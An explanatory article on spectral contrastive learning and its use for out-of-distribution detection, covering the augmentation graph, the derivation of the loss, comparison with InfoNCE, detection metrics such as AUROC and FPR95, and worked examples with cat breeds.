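# Spectral contrastive learning for out-of-distribution detection

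## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from learned features

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags test inputs that do not come from the same distribution as a model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID). Without OOD detection, an image classifier assigns one of its known labels to every image, often with high confidence. Spectral contrastive learning is one way to train the neural network that a detector uses. It trains the network on pairs of inputs treated as similar, and its optimal solution has an exact mathematical description. Researchers have used that description to prove when OOD inputs can be distinguished from ID inputs.

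"Spectral" refers here to the eigenvectors of a matrix, the directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. The matrix represents a graph whose vertices are inputs, and the weight of each edge measures how similar two inputs are. The word does not refer here to image frequencies, which also appear in work on detection. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024), for instance, defines kinds of unfamiliarity by splitting images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. It also does not refer to the spectral norm of a network's weights, the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector.

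### The detection task

Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use cat breeds to illustrate the problem. Suppose the known classes are two breeds, the Ragdoll and the Sphynx. A photograph of a Scottish Fold is near OOD because it belongs to no known class but closely resembles the ID data. A photograph of a dog is far OOD. A good system names the breed of every Ragdoll and Sphynx and rejects the Scottish Fold and the dog.

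The detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$ and flags the input when $S(x)$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$. If the training photographs carry breed labels, the system has to classify the breed as well as reject unfamiliar inputs. Du and colleagues also define a version without labels, in which the detector only has to decide whether an input is familiar.

An input can be unfamiliar in two ways, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats as separate axes. Semantic shift means a new class, such as a bicycle shown to a system that has no bicycle class. Covariate shift means known classes under changed conditions, such as familiar objects at night. Most work on OOD detection aims to reject only semantic shift. As *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, points out, a blurry photograph of a dog is still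 a photograph of a dog, and a classifier trained on dogs should label it as one. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) mentions medical image classification as an exception, since caution may justify rejecting anything that departs from the training distribution.

Detectors do not distinguish semantic shift from covariate shift very well. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading methods rely heavily on covariate shift even though their purpose is to find new classes. This works on far OOD data, which usually differs in style as well as content. It works much less well when the test also contains known classes in a new style, because the detector tends to reject those too. A good result on far OOD data is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises new classes.

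Researchers also define near and far OOD differently. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near datasets have only a semantic shift, while far datasets also have an obvious change of style. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, version 1.5 counts other object photographs (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clean division by meaning, so they sorted the datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors, which makes near OOD harder partly by construction.

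### How training shapes a feature

A feature is the vector that a trained network assigns to an input, typically the output of one of its last layers. It may have 512 or 2,048 dimensions. Detection from features works when ID inputs occupy some regions of feature space and OOD inputs fall elsewhere. If the training data contains no Scottish Fold cats, the location of their features depends on which differences between inputs the network learned to encode under its training loss.

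The usual loss is cross-entropy. The final layer of a classifier turns the feature into one number per class, a logit $f_c(x)$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities $p_c(x) = e^{f_c(x)} / \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$. For an input whose correct class is $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\log p_y(x).$$

This formula contains no pairs of inputs, but it still pulls inputs of one class together indirectly, because each logit measures how well the feature lines up with a weight vector for that class, and all Ragdolls share the same weight vector. The loss gives the network no reason to record anything beyond the class. Winkens and colleagues argue in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) that supervised training may discard dimensions of the input that detection needs but classification does not. For example, fur length alone separates a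 Ragdoll, which has long fur, from a Sphynx, which has almost none. A network trained on these two breeds gains little from recording ear shape, even though folded ears distinguish the Scottish Fold from both.

Contrastive learning works on pairs explicitly, and its self-supervised form needs no labels. The best-known version is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. From each of the $N$ images in a training batch, SimCLR makes two altered copies by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The two copies form a positive pair. An encoder network produces the feature of each copy, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps that feature to a shorter vector $z$. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ the loss is

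$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature, and the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch. This is a form of the InfoNCE loss. The numerator pulls the two copies of one image together. The denominator pushes each copy away from every copy of every other image, which with a batch of 8,192 images means 16,382 negatives per pair. After training, Chen and colleagues throw the projection head away and keep the encoder's features.

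Two different Ragdolls count as negatives here, so the loss pushes them apart, and ears may be as useful as fur for distinguishing them. But what the network learns also depends on how the images are altered. With cropping alone, two pieces of one photograph usually share their colours, so the network can match them by colour without learning much else. When Chen and colleagues raised the strength of colour distortion from one eighth to full, the features' accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while an ordinary supervised network's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.7%.

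Supervised contrastive learning puts the labels back in. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, count every other copy in the batch with the same label as a positive. Writing $P(i)$ for that set, the loss for copy $i$ is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}.$$

When labels define the positive pairs, the contrastive loss pulls the features of all Ragdoll images together and pushes them away from those of Sphynx images. In "Supervised Contrastive Learning", moving the average over positives inside the logarithm cut ImageNet accuracy from 78.7% to 67.4%. The spectral contrastive loss can use positive pairs chosen with or without labels, but it replaces the logarithm and exponentials with simpler terms.

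### Reading features and outputs

A contrastive network outputs vectors, so the standard way to test what it has learned is to train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the frozen network's features. If the probe does well, flat boundaries in feature space already separate the classes. The ImageNet accuracies for SimCLR above come from such probes.

For detection, Du and colleagues have the probe classify inputs as ID or OOD instead of predicting their class. Their theoretical measure is the lowest error that any linear classifier can reach on this task. It suits proofs because it depends only on where the features lie. It is also optimistic, since training the probe takes examples labelled as OOD, and a deployed detector usually has none from the classes it will encounter.

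Ordinary detectors therefore rely on scores that need only ID training data. Some scores measure distances between features, while the two simplest are computed from a classifier's outputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the maximum softmax probability, $\max_c p_c(x)$, and treated a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input. This confidence is badly misleading if taken at face value, since their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The score can still work because detection only requires that real digits usually score higher than unfamiliar inputs.

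Softmax throws away some information that could help. Take a two-class network that gives one input the logits 8 and 3, and another the logits 5 and 0. The softmax confidence is 99.3% for both, since only the difference between the logits counts. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps their overall size, the energy

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)},$$

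given here with its temperature constant set to 1. Higher energy suggests OOD. The two inputs have energies of about −8.01 and −5.01, so the second looks less familiar. Liu and colleagues show a real case from a network trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image and a photographed house number got nearly the same softmax confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so the two signals partly cancel when added.

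### AUROC and FPR95

The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares detectors without fixing a threshold or a mix of ID and OOD inputs, both of which plain accuracy requires. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

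Suppose a detector scores ten photographs, with higher scores meaning less familiar:

| Photographs | OOD scores |
|---|---|
| Six Ragdolls and Sphynxes (ID) | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Four Scottish Folds (OOD) | 0.25, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 |

The six ID and four OOD photographs form 24 pairs of one ID and one OOD photograph. The Scottish Fold at 0.25 scores higher than four of the ID photographs, the one at 0.50 scores higher than five, and the other two score higher than all six. The OOD photograph therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%. Accepting at least 95% of six ID photographs means accepting all six, so the detector must accept every score up to 0.60. It then also accepts two of the four Scottish Folds, so FPR95 is 50%.

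If the ID photograph at 0.60 had scored 0.35 instead, FPR95 would fall from 50% to 25%, while AUROC would rise only to 91.7%. FPR95 is sensitive to the few ID inputs that the detector scores as most unfamiliar.

Papers also disagree about which inputs this metric treats as positives. Liu and colleagues use ID inputs, as in the definition above, and so do Du and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues use OOD inputs, so their version fixes the share of OOD inputs caught and measures the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected. In the ten-photograph example, that is two of the six ID photographs, or 33%. AUROC is the same either way, so it is safer to compare across papers.

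The two measures can even disagree about which score is better. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Liu and colleagues, switching from softmax to energy cut average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.04% to 33.01%, but raised average AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On house numbers alone FPR95 improved, from 48.49% to 35.59%, while AUROC got slightly worse. The AUROC figures that Zhang and colleagues report, in per cent, give a more modest picture of energy:

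| ID data | Softmax, near | Energy, near | Softmax, far | Energy, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 87.58 | 90.73 | 91.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 80.91 | 77.76 | 79.77 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 82.50 | 90.13 | 90.86 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02 | 75.89 | 85.23 | 89.47 |

The energy score does better than the other score on far OOD inputs in every case, but on near OOD inputs only for CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 is also the exception in that both scores do worse on far OOD inputs than on near ones, though far inputs are supposed to be easier to detect.

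Changing the training loss does not reliably beat this baseline either. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compares cross-entropy with three other losses on the same small network. One is the triplet loss, an older method related to contrastive learning, which pulls an input towards one example of its class and away from one example of another class. On CIFAR-10, the triplet loss did slightly better on near OOD, with an AUROC of 88.85% against 88.23% for cross-entropy. On ImageNet-200, which has twenty times as many classes, it did much worse, with 74.44% against 83.54%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because each network used the detection score customary for its type. The triplet network used distance to the nearest training feature, while the cross-entropy network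 used a score computed from softmax probabilities.

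## What the spectral contrastive loss optimises

In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) designed their loss to produce the features used in spectral clustering, an older method. Spectral clustering builds a graph of similar data points and uses the leading eigenvectors of the graph's matrix as features, because points in the same cluster then get similar vectors. But the matrix needs a row for every point, which is impractical when the points are all the images a camera might take. HaoChen and colleagues therefore looked for a loss on pairs of inputs that a neural network could minimise and that would lead to the same eigenvectors.

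### The augmentation graph

The vertices of the augmentation graph are all the copies that cropping, colour distortion and similar changes could make from any image in the population. The population is everything the data source could supply, and the training set is a small sample of it. HaoChen and colleagues assume the number of vertices is finite but enormous so that they can use sums and matrices. They extend the results to infinite sets in an appendix.

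Let $\mathcal{A}(x \mid \bar{x})$ be the probability that altering the image $\bar{x}$ yields the copy $x$. The edge between two copies $x$ and $x'$ has the weight

$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\left[\mathcal{A}(x \mid \bar{x})\,\mathcal{A}(x' \mid \bar{x})\right].$$

The weight of the edge between $x$ and $x'$ is the probability of drawing them as a positive pair, which means that altering a randomly chosen image twice, independently, gives $x$ as the first copy and $x'$ as the second. The weights add up to 1. Two overlapping crops of one Ragdoll cat photograph have a positive weight. A crop of a Ragdoll and a crop of a dog have a weight of practically zero, since hardly any photograph could yield both. Two very different Ragdolls may have no edge between them, but a chain of intermediate Ragdolls, each similar to the next, can connect them. The definition uses no labels, although the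 same construction works with edges based on labels.

The total weight of a vertex, its degree, is the probability that a random altered copy is $x$. The normalised adjacency matrix $\bar{A}$ divides each edge weight by the square root of the product of the two degrees:

$$w_x = \sum_{x'} w_{xx'}, \qquad \bar{A}_{xx'} = \frac{w_{xx'}}{\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}}.$$

Without this division, copies that turn up often would have heavy edges for that reason alone.

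The matrix scales each eigenvector $v_i$ by its eigenvalue, $\gamma_i$. For this graph the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, and the largest is exactly 1. *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison, 2022) relates them to how much a function of the input changes between the two copies in a positive pair. Dividing each entry of $v_i$ by $\sqrt{w_x}$ gives a function whose average square is 1, and the average squared difference between its values on the two copies is $2 - 2\gamma_i$. An eigenvalue near 1 therefore corresponds to a property that alteration hardly ever changes, ideally including a cat's breed, while a low eigenvalue corresponds to one that often differs between two copies of the same image.

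### From the matrix to a loss on pairs

Suppose the feature has $k$ dimensions. Give each vertex a row $u_x$ of $k$ numbers, stack the rows into a matrix $F$, and choose $F$ so that $FF^\top$ comes as close as possible to $\bar{A}$ in total squared error:

$$\left\|\bar{A} - FF^\top\right\|_F^2 = \sum_{x,x'} \left(\bar{A}_{xx'} - u_x \cdot u_{x'}\right)^2.$$

The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, a classical result on approximating matrices, solves this problem. The full matrix is a sum with one term per eigenvector, $\bar{A} = \sum_i \gamma_i v_i v_i^\top$. The product $FF^\top$ has room for only $k$ such terms, and the theorem shows that the best choice keeps the $k$ with the largest eigenvalues. The solution is

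$$\hat{F} = \left[\sqrt{\gamma_1}\,v_1, \ldots, \sqrt{\gamma_k}\,v_k\right] R,$$

where $R$ is any rotation or reflection of the $k$-dimensional space. It is arbitrary because it changes no dot product. The square roots require eigenvalues that are not negative, which holds for this graph. For graphs where it fails, a follow-up paper, *Beyond Separability* (2022), uses the best approximation among matrices without negative eigenvalues.

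To get a loss for a network, write $u_x = \sqrt{w_x}\, f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the feature, and expand one term of the squared error:

$$\left(\frac{w_{xx'}}{\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}} - \sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}\, f(x)\cdot f(x')\right)^2 = \frac{w_{xx'}^2}{w_x w_{x'}} - 2\,w_{xx'}\, f(x)\cdot f(x') + w_x w_{x'} \left(f(x)\cdot f(x')\right)^2.$$

The term $w_{xx'}^2/(w_x w_{x'})$ does not depend on $f$, so it cannot affect the minimum. The factor $w_{xx'}$ is the probability of drawing $x$ and $x'$ as a positive pair, and $w_x w_{x'}$ is the probability of drawing them independently. Summing over all pairs therefore turns the other two terms into averages, and the result is the spectral contrastive loss:

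$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}_{x,x^+}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x,x^-}\left[\left(f(x)\cdot f(x^-)\right)^2\right].$$

Here $x$ and $x^+$ form a positive pair, and $x^-$ is a copy of an independently drawn image, so $(x, x^-)$ is a negative pair.

At the minimum, coordinate $i$ of the feature is $\sqrt{\gamma_i}\, v_i(x)/\sqrt{w_x}$, up to the rotation $R$, and the loss equals $-(\gamma_1^2 + \cdots + \gamma_k^2)$.

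The loss can also be understood without eigenvectors. If the dot product of each pair could take any value, the best value would be $w_{xx'}/(w_x w_{x'})$, which is how many times more often the two copies occur as a positive pair than they would by chance. *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (Dai, Li and Schuurmans, 2026) derives the same loss from this ratio. A feature with $k$ dimensions can only approximate the ratios, and the loss weights the error on each pair $x, x'$ in proportion to $w_x w_{x'}$, so rare inputs have little influence on the fit.

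How much the rotation matters depends on how the features are used. HaoChen and colleagues prove that a linear probe does equally well after any invertible linear transformation, even if each input's feature vector is also multiplied by its own positive factor. A rotation preserves distances between features, but a general linear transformation changes them, and so does rescaling each vector separately.

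### A four-vertex example

Take two copies of Ragdoll photographs (vertices 1 and 2) and two of Sphynx photographs (3 and 4), each with degree $w_x = 1/4$, and let

$$\bar{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Because the degrees are equal, each row can be read as probabilities. The positive partner of vertex 1 is the same copy again with probability 0.6, the other Ragdoll with probability 0.3, and each Sphynx with probability 0.05. The symmetry of the matrix gives the eigenvectors directly:

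| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 1, 1)/2$ | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1 | Nothing |
| $(1, 1, -1, -1)/2$ | 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.8 | Ragdolls from Sphynxes |
| $(1, -1, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 | One Ragdoll from the other |
| $(0, 0, 1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 | One Sphynx from the other |

With $k = 2$, the minimum keeps the eigenvalues 1 and 0.8. Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the rows (0.5, 0.447) for the Ragdolls and (0.5, −0.447) for the Sphynxes. Dividing these rows by $\sqrt{w_x} = 0.5$ gives the features (1, 0.894) for both Ragdolls and (1, −0.894) for both Sphynxes.

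The dot product of two features is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 within a breed and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 across breeds. A positive pair stays within one breed with probability 0.9, so the average dot product over positive pairs is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64. Two independent draws share a breed half the time, so their average squared dot product is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64. The loss is −2 × 1.64 + 1.64 = −1.64, which matches −(1² + 0.8²).

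A network that gave every input the same feature could reach a loss of −1 at best. The loss needs both terms because the squared term alone would favour setting all features to zero, and the positive-pair term alone would make them grow without limit.

A third dimension would lower the loss by 0.3² = 0.09, to −1.73. But two eigenvectors share the eigenvalue 0.3, and the loss does not determine which one to use. The third coordinate could be 0.775 for one Ragdoll, −0.775 for the other and 0 for both Sphynxes. It could equally be 0.548 for one cat of each breed and −0.548 for the other. Either way, it distinguishes cats of the same breed, which a breed classifier does not need to do but a detector may. A fourth dimension would lower the loss to −1.82 and reproduce the matrix exactly.

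A vertex forms a positive pair with itself 2.4 times as often as expected by chance, with its breed partner 1.2 times as often, and with a vertex of the other breed 0.2 times as often. The two-dimensional features reproduce the 0.2 exactly but replace both 2.4 and 1.2 with their average, 1.8, so they lose the distinction between a vertex and its breed partner.

### Estimating the loss on a minibatch

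Training never builds the graph. At each step, HaoChen and colleagues make two altered copies of each of $B$ images, as in SimCLR, and compute the features $z_i$ and $z_i'$. The loss for the batch is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = -\frac{2}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} z_i \cdot z_i' + \frac{1}{B(B-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left(z_i \cdot z_j'\right)^2.$$

A batch of 512 images, the size HaoChen and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, gives 512 positive pairs and 261,632 negative pairs. The squared sum leaves out $i = j$ because those two copies come from the same image and are not independent. Without those terms, the expected batch loss equals the population loss at any batch size, provided the images are drawn independently from the population.

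Unlike the spectral contrastive loss, the losses used by Barlow Twins and VICReg give biased gradients on minibatches, as Dai and colleagues point out. Both methods train on positive pairs without explicit negatives. Barlow Twins, for example, computes averages over the batch and then squares them, so random errors in the averages do not cancel out. Dai and colleagues conclude that both methods need large batches, even though avoiding large batches was one motivation for Barlow Twins.

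An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. In the four-vertex example with the ideal features, a batch of two images has a loss of −3.6 + 0.04 = −3.56 if one image yields two Ragdoll copies and the other yields two Sphynx copies. If both images yield only Ragdoll copies, the loss is −3.6 + 3.24 = −0.36. The average over all possible batches is −1.64, but no batch of two has a loss close to that.

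### How the formula differs from InfoNCE

SimCLR's InfoNCE loss expands into two terms, the negative of the positive pair's similarity divided by the temperature $\tau$, and the logarithm of the summed exponentials. HaoChen and colleagues note that the spectral loss drops the positive pair from the second term and replaces the logarithm of summed exponentials with an average of squares.

The spectral loss and InfoNCE differ in how strongly they push each negative away from $x$. *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) derives the gradients of both. Under the spectral loss, the push on a negative is proportional to its dot product with $x$. Under InfoNCE, it is proportional to the negative's share of the summed exponentials. Suppose two negatives have dot products of 0.9 and 0.1 with $x$. The spectral loss pushes the closer one away 9 times as hard as the other. InfoNCE pushes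 it about 2.2 times as hard at a temperature of 1, and almost 3,000 times as hard at a temperature of 0.1. Lowering the temperature therefore makes InfoNCE concentrate more on the most similar negatives, and the spectral loss has no equivalent setting.

The two losses also favour different angles between the features of unrelated inputs. The spectral loss penalises the square of their dot product, which is smallest at zero, so it pushes the features towards a right angle and pulls them back if they go further. InfoNCE keeps pushing them towards opposite directions, as far as the other features allow.

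Increasing the batch size, and so the number of negatives, also changes what InfoNCE optimises, whereas in the spectral loss it only makes the estimate more precise. *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) accordingly defines a separate population InfoNCE loss for each combination of temperature and number of negatives.

Johnson and colleagues show that, despite these differences, both losses reach their minimum over all possible similarity functions at the same ratio, $w_{xx'}/(w_x w_{x'})$, although InfoNCE determines it only up to a constant factor within each connected part of the graph. The spectral loss fits the dot product to this ratio, while InfoNCE fits $e^{f(x)\cdot f(x')/\tau}$. In the four-vertex example, the ratio is six times as large for breed partners as for cats of different breeds. An ideal InfoNCE solution would therefore make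 the dot product for breed partners larger by $\tau \log 6$, or about 0.18 at a temperature of 0.1.

Other losses can also approximate the eigenvectors. Johnson and colleagues trained models on two small synthetic tasks where they could compute the true ratios, and recovered good approximations of the eigenvectors from several losses, including InfoNCE. InfoNCE required an extra step, kernel principal component analysis, which extracts the main directions of variation from the exponentiated similarities. At the ideal minimum of the spectral loss, however, the features themselves are the eigenvectors after rescaling and rotation, which is far more convenient for a proof.

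### Feature length and the authors' code

The spectral loss depends on the length of the features, unlike SimCLR's loss, which compares them only by angle. The population determines the ideal length. Suppose the graph consists of two disconnected clusters, one with 90% of the probability and the other with 10%. With $k = 2$, the ideal features have length $1/\sqrt{0.9} \approx 1.05$ in the large cluster and $1/\sqrt{0.1} \approx 3.16$ in the small one. A long feature can therefore indicate a rare kind of input, and rescaling all features to length 1 would remove that information.

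The released code, HaoChen's *spectral contrastive learning* (2021), shortens features longer than $\sqrt{\mu}$ to that length and leaves shorter ones unchanged, where $\mu$ is a setting that the user chooses. It then divides the whole loss by $\mu$. The supplied configurations set $\mu = 1$ for CIFAR-10 and $\mu = 10$ for ImageNet. The paper describes a final step that projects each feature to a ball of radius $\sqrt{\mu}$, which Johnson and colleagues took to mean that every feature ends up with the same length. The cap is not part of the loss itself, and the formula in kooplearn, a software library that offers the same loss for modelling how systems change over time, does not include it.

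The cap can change the solution substantially. Before rotation, the first coordinate of the ideal feature is 1 for every input, because the leading eigenvector has the entries $\sqrt{w_x}$. With $\mu = 1$, that coordinate alone would reach the maximum length. In the four-vertex example, the ideal features have length 1.34. Under a cap of 1, the best features become (0.775, 0.632) and (0.775, −0.632), and the loss rises from −1.64 to −1.32. A third dimension, with an eigenvalue of 0.3, would no longer help, because shrinking the other two coordinates to make room for it would raise the loss by more than the third coordinate would lower it. A tight cap therefore suppresses weaker eigenvectors even when the network has enough output dimensions to represent them. Johnson and colleagues found a similar effect in synthetic tests, where fixing the length of the features made the recovered eigenvectors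 less accurate.

The formula also may not describe the features people use. In HaoChen and colleagues' experiments, the loss is applied to the output of a small projection network, but the linear probe takes its input from an earlier layer, as in SimCLR. The eigenvector description applies to the output, and the derivation does not guarantee that the earlier layer has the same form.

### What is exact only in the ideal case

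The expansion of the squared error uses only algebra, so it holds for any function $f$. For the minimum to consist of the top $k$ eigenvectors, the loss must be taken over the whole population, and $f$ must be able to assign any vector to any input, or at least come from a network flexible enough to represent one of the ideal solutions. HaoChen and colleagues assume such a network in their theorem on linear classification. They also assume that training finds an ideal solution.

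When the network cannot represent the ideal solution, it may learn quite different features. Suppose that vertices 1 and 3 in the example show cats sitting, vertices 2 and 4 show cats lying down, and the network can respond only to posture. The best two-dimensional features it can produce are (1, 0.548) for sitting cats and (1, −0.548) for lying ones, with a loss of −1.09. These features no longer separate the breeds, even though the graph is unchanged.

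Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, work out the best solution for networks that apply a trainable linear map to fixed features. The eigenvectors then come, in effect, from the normalised adjacency matrix projected onto the functions that such a network can express. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (2022) also studies the best solution within a given class of functions instead of among all functions.

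Restricting the network can also help, because a finite training set alone determines very little. Two training images almost never yield the same altered copy, so a graph built only from the training set would split into disconnected components, one per image. The eigenvalue 1 would then occur once for every image, and an unrestricted function could reach the minimum by grouping the components arbitrarily. HaoChen and colleagues avoid this by working with the population graph. They connect it to training through the loss, since a low training loss implies a low population loss when the network has limited complexity and there are enough images.

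Saunshi and colleagues doubt that real augmentation graphs have enough overlap for this to explain the success of contrastive learning. For each CIFAR-10 class, they trained a network to identify which of the 5,000 training images an unseen augmented copy came from. Average accuracy across the ten classes was above 99.5%. One of their lemmas implies that when images are this easy to identify, the graph's leading eigenvalues are about 0.99 or higher, as long as $k$ is much smaller than the number of images. With eigenvalues so close together, the loss is nearly the same whichever of the corresponding eigenvectors are learned. However, HaoChen and colleagues already expect hardly any overlap in a finite sample like the one tested, so the result is weaker evidence about the population graph.

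In a synthetic test by Saunshi and colleagues, two sets of features reached the same minimal contrastive loss of 4.939, but one allowed perfect classification and the other did no better than guessing. The inputs were strings of +1s and −1s, and the alterations shrank the irrelevant entries without changing their signs, so altered copies of different inputs were never identical. A linear network had a higher loss, 5.134, but reached 99.5% accuracy because it was too simple to represent the useless solution.

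If augmenting images in the population could never produce a given OOD photograph, that photograph is not a vertex of the graph, and the eigenvectors assign it no feature. The trained network still outputs a feature for it, but that feature depends on how the network generalises, which the formula for the minimum does not describe. A theorem about detecting such a photograph needs either a larger graph that contains it or an assumption about the network.

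## The original guarantee and how the loss performed

HaoChen and colleagues proved a guarantee about classification, not detection. It bounds the error of the best linear probe on features that minimise the population loss. The probe labels an image by majority vote over its altered copies, and its error $\mathcal{E}(f)$ is the share of images in the population it labels wrongly.

### Few edges between classes, many within clusters

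The guarantee requires few edges between classes. HaoChen and colleagues assume that some classifier, however complex, can guess an original image's class from one altered copy with a very small error rate $\alpha$. Crops that show only grass would raise $\alpha$ because they don't reveal the class. A small $\alpha$ keeps edges between classes rare, because the classifier can assign the two copies in a positive pair to different classes only if it is wrong about at least one of them, which happens with probability at most $2\alpha$.

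The guarantee also needs clusters that hold together. For a group $S$ of vertices, the conductance

$$\phi(S) = \Pr\left[x^+ \notin S \mid x \in S\right]$$

is the probability that the positive partner of a random member of $S$ lies outside $S$. Divide all the vertices into $i$ groups, look at the group with the highest conductance, and choose the division that makes this value as low as possible:

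$$\rho_i = \min_{S_1, \ldots, S_i} \max\{\phi(S_1), \ldots, \phi(S_i)\}.$$

If the graph has $m$ clusters, $\rho_m$ is close to zero, but $\rho_{m+1}$ is larger because dividing the graph into one more group requires cutting through a cluster. The guarantee assumes that $\rho_{m+1}$ is at least some value $\rho$.

In the four-vertex example, dividing the cats by breed gives both groups a conductance of 0.1, so $\rho_2 = 0.1$. Any division into three groups leaves two vertices on their own, each with a conductance of 0.4, so $\rho_3 = 0.4$ and the graph has two clusters in this sense.

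A cluster connected by a chain of intermediate images can still be easy to split. *Dynamics Over Landscape* (2025) compares augmentations that rotate an input. Rotation through all angles connects a class strongly, while a thin ring of connections leaves only a small gap between the leading eigenvalues.

### The theorem and the number of dimensions

Let $r$ be the number of classes and $k \geq 2r$ the number of feature dimensions, and suppose the network can represent an ideal solution $f^*$. Theorem 3.8 of the paper then gives

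$$\mathcal{E}(f^*) \leq \tilde{O}\left(\frac{\alpha}{\rho_{\lfloor k/2 \rfloor}^2}\right),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides a constant and logarithmic factors in $k$. If $k > 2m$, the bound becomes $\tilde{O}(\alpha/\rho^2)$. With no edges at all between classes, the probe makes no errors. Because of the hidden constant, the theorem does not predict an accuracy for any real dataset.

A class can contain several clusters. If every breed of cat and dog forms a cluster, the same features support a probe that identifies breeds and a probe that separates cats from dogs. But the number of dimensions needed depends on the number of clusters. With 120 breeds, the theorem requires more than 240 dimensions even if the only task is to separate cats from dogs.

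This is because $m$ disconnected clusters produce the eigenvalue 1 exactly $m$ times. With fewer than $m$ dimensions, the features must leave out some of the corresponding eigenvectors, so two clusters from different classes may get the same feature. The factor of two comes from the proof, and a more general version in the appendix allows any factor above one, but with a larger constant.

### Why the eigenvectors recover the labels

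The argument is easiest to follow with two classes and $N$ vertices of equal degree. Let $g$ be the vector of 0s and 1s that the best classifier assigns to the vertices. A standard identity for graphs gives

$$g^\top (I - \bar{A})\, g = \frac{N}{2} \Pr\left[g(x) \neq g(x^+)\right] \leq N\alpha.$$

Now split $g$ into its components along the eigenvectors of $\bar{A}$. A component along $v_i$ contributes its squared length times $1 - \gamma_i$ to the left-hand side. Beyond the first $k$ eigenvectors, that factor is at least $1 - \gamma_{k+1}$, so the part of $g$ that the features omit, $g_\perp$, must be small:

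$$\frac{1}{N}\|g_\perp\|^2 \leq \frac{\alpha}{1 - \gamma_{k+1}}.$$

The rest of $g$ is a weighted sum of the first $k$ eigenvectors, which a linear probe can output, so the left-hand side is the probe's mean squared error. With a threshold of 0.5, each wrong label has a squared error of at least 0.25, so the share of wrong labels is at most four times the mean squared error.

The last step replaces the eigenvalue with $\rho$. A higher-order Cheeger inequality from graph theory shows that a graph can have many eigenvalues near 1 only if it can be cut into many weakly connected parts. Up to a logarithmic factor, $1 - \gamma_{k+1}$ is at least on the order of $\rho_{\lfloor k/2 \rfloor}^2$.

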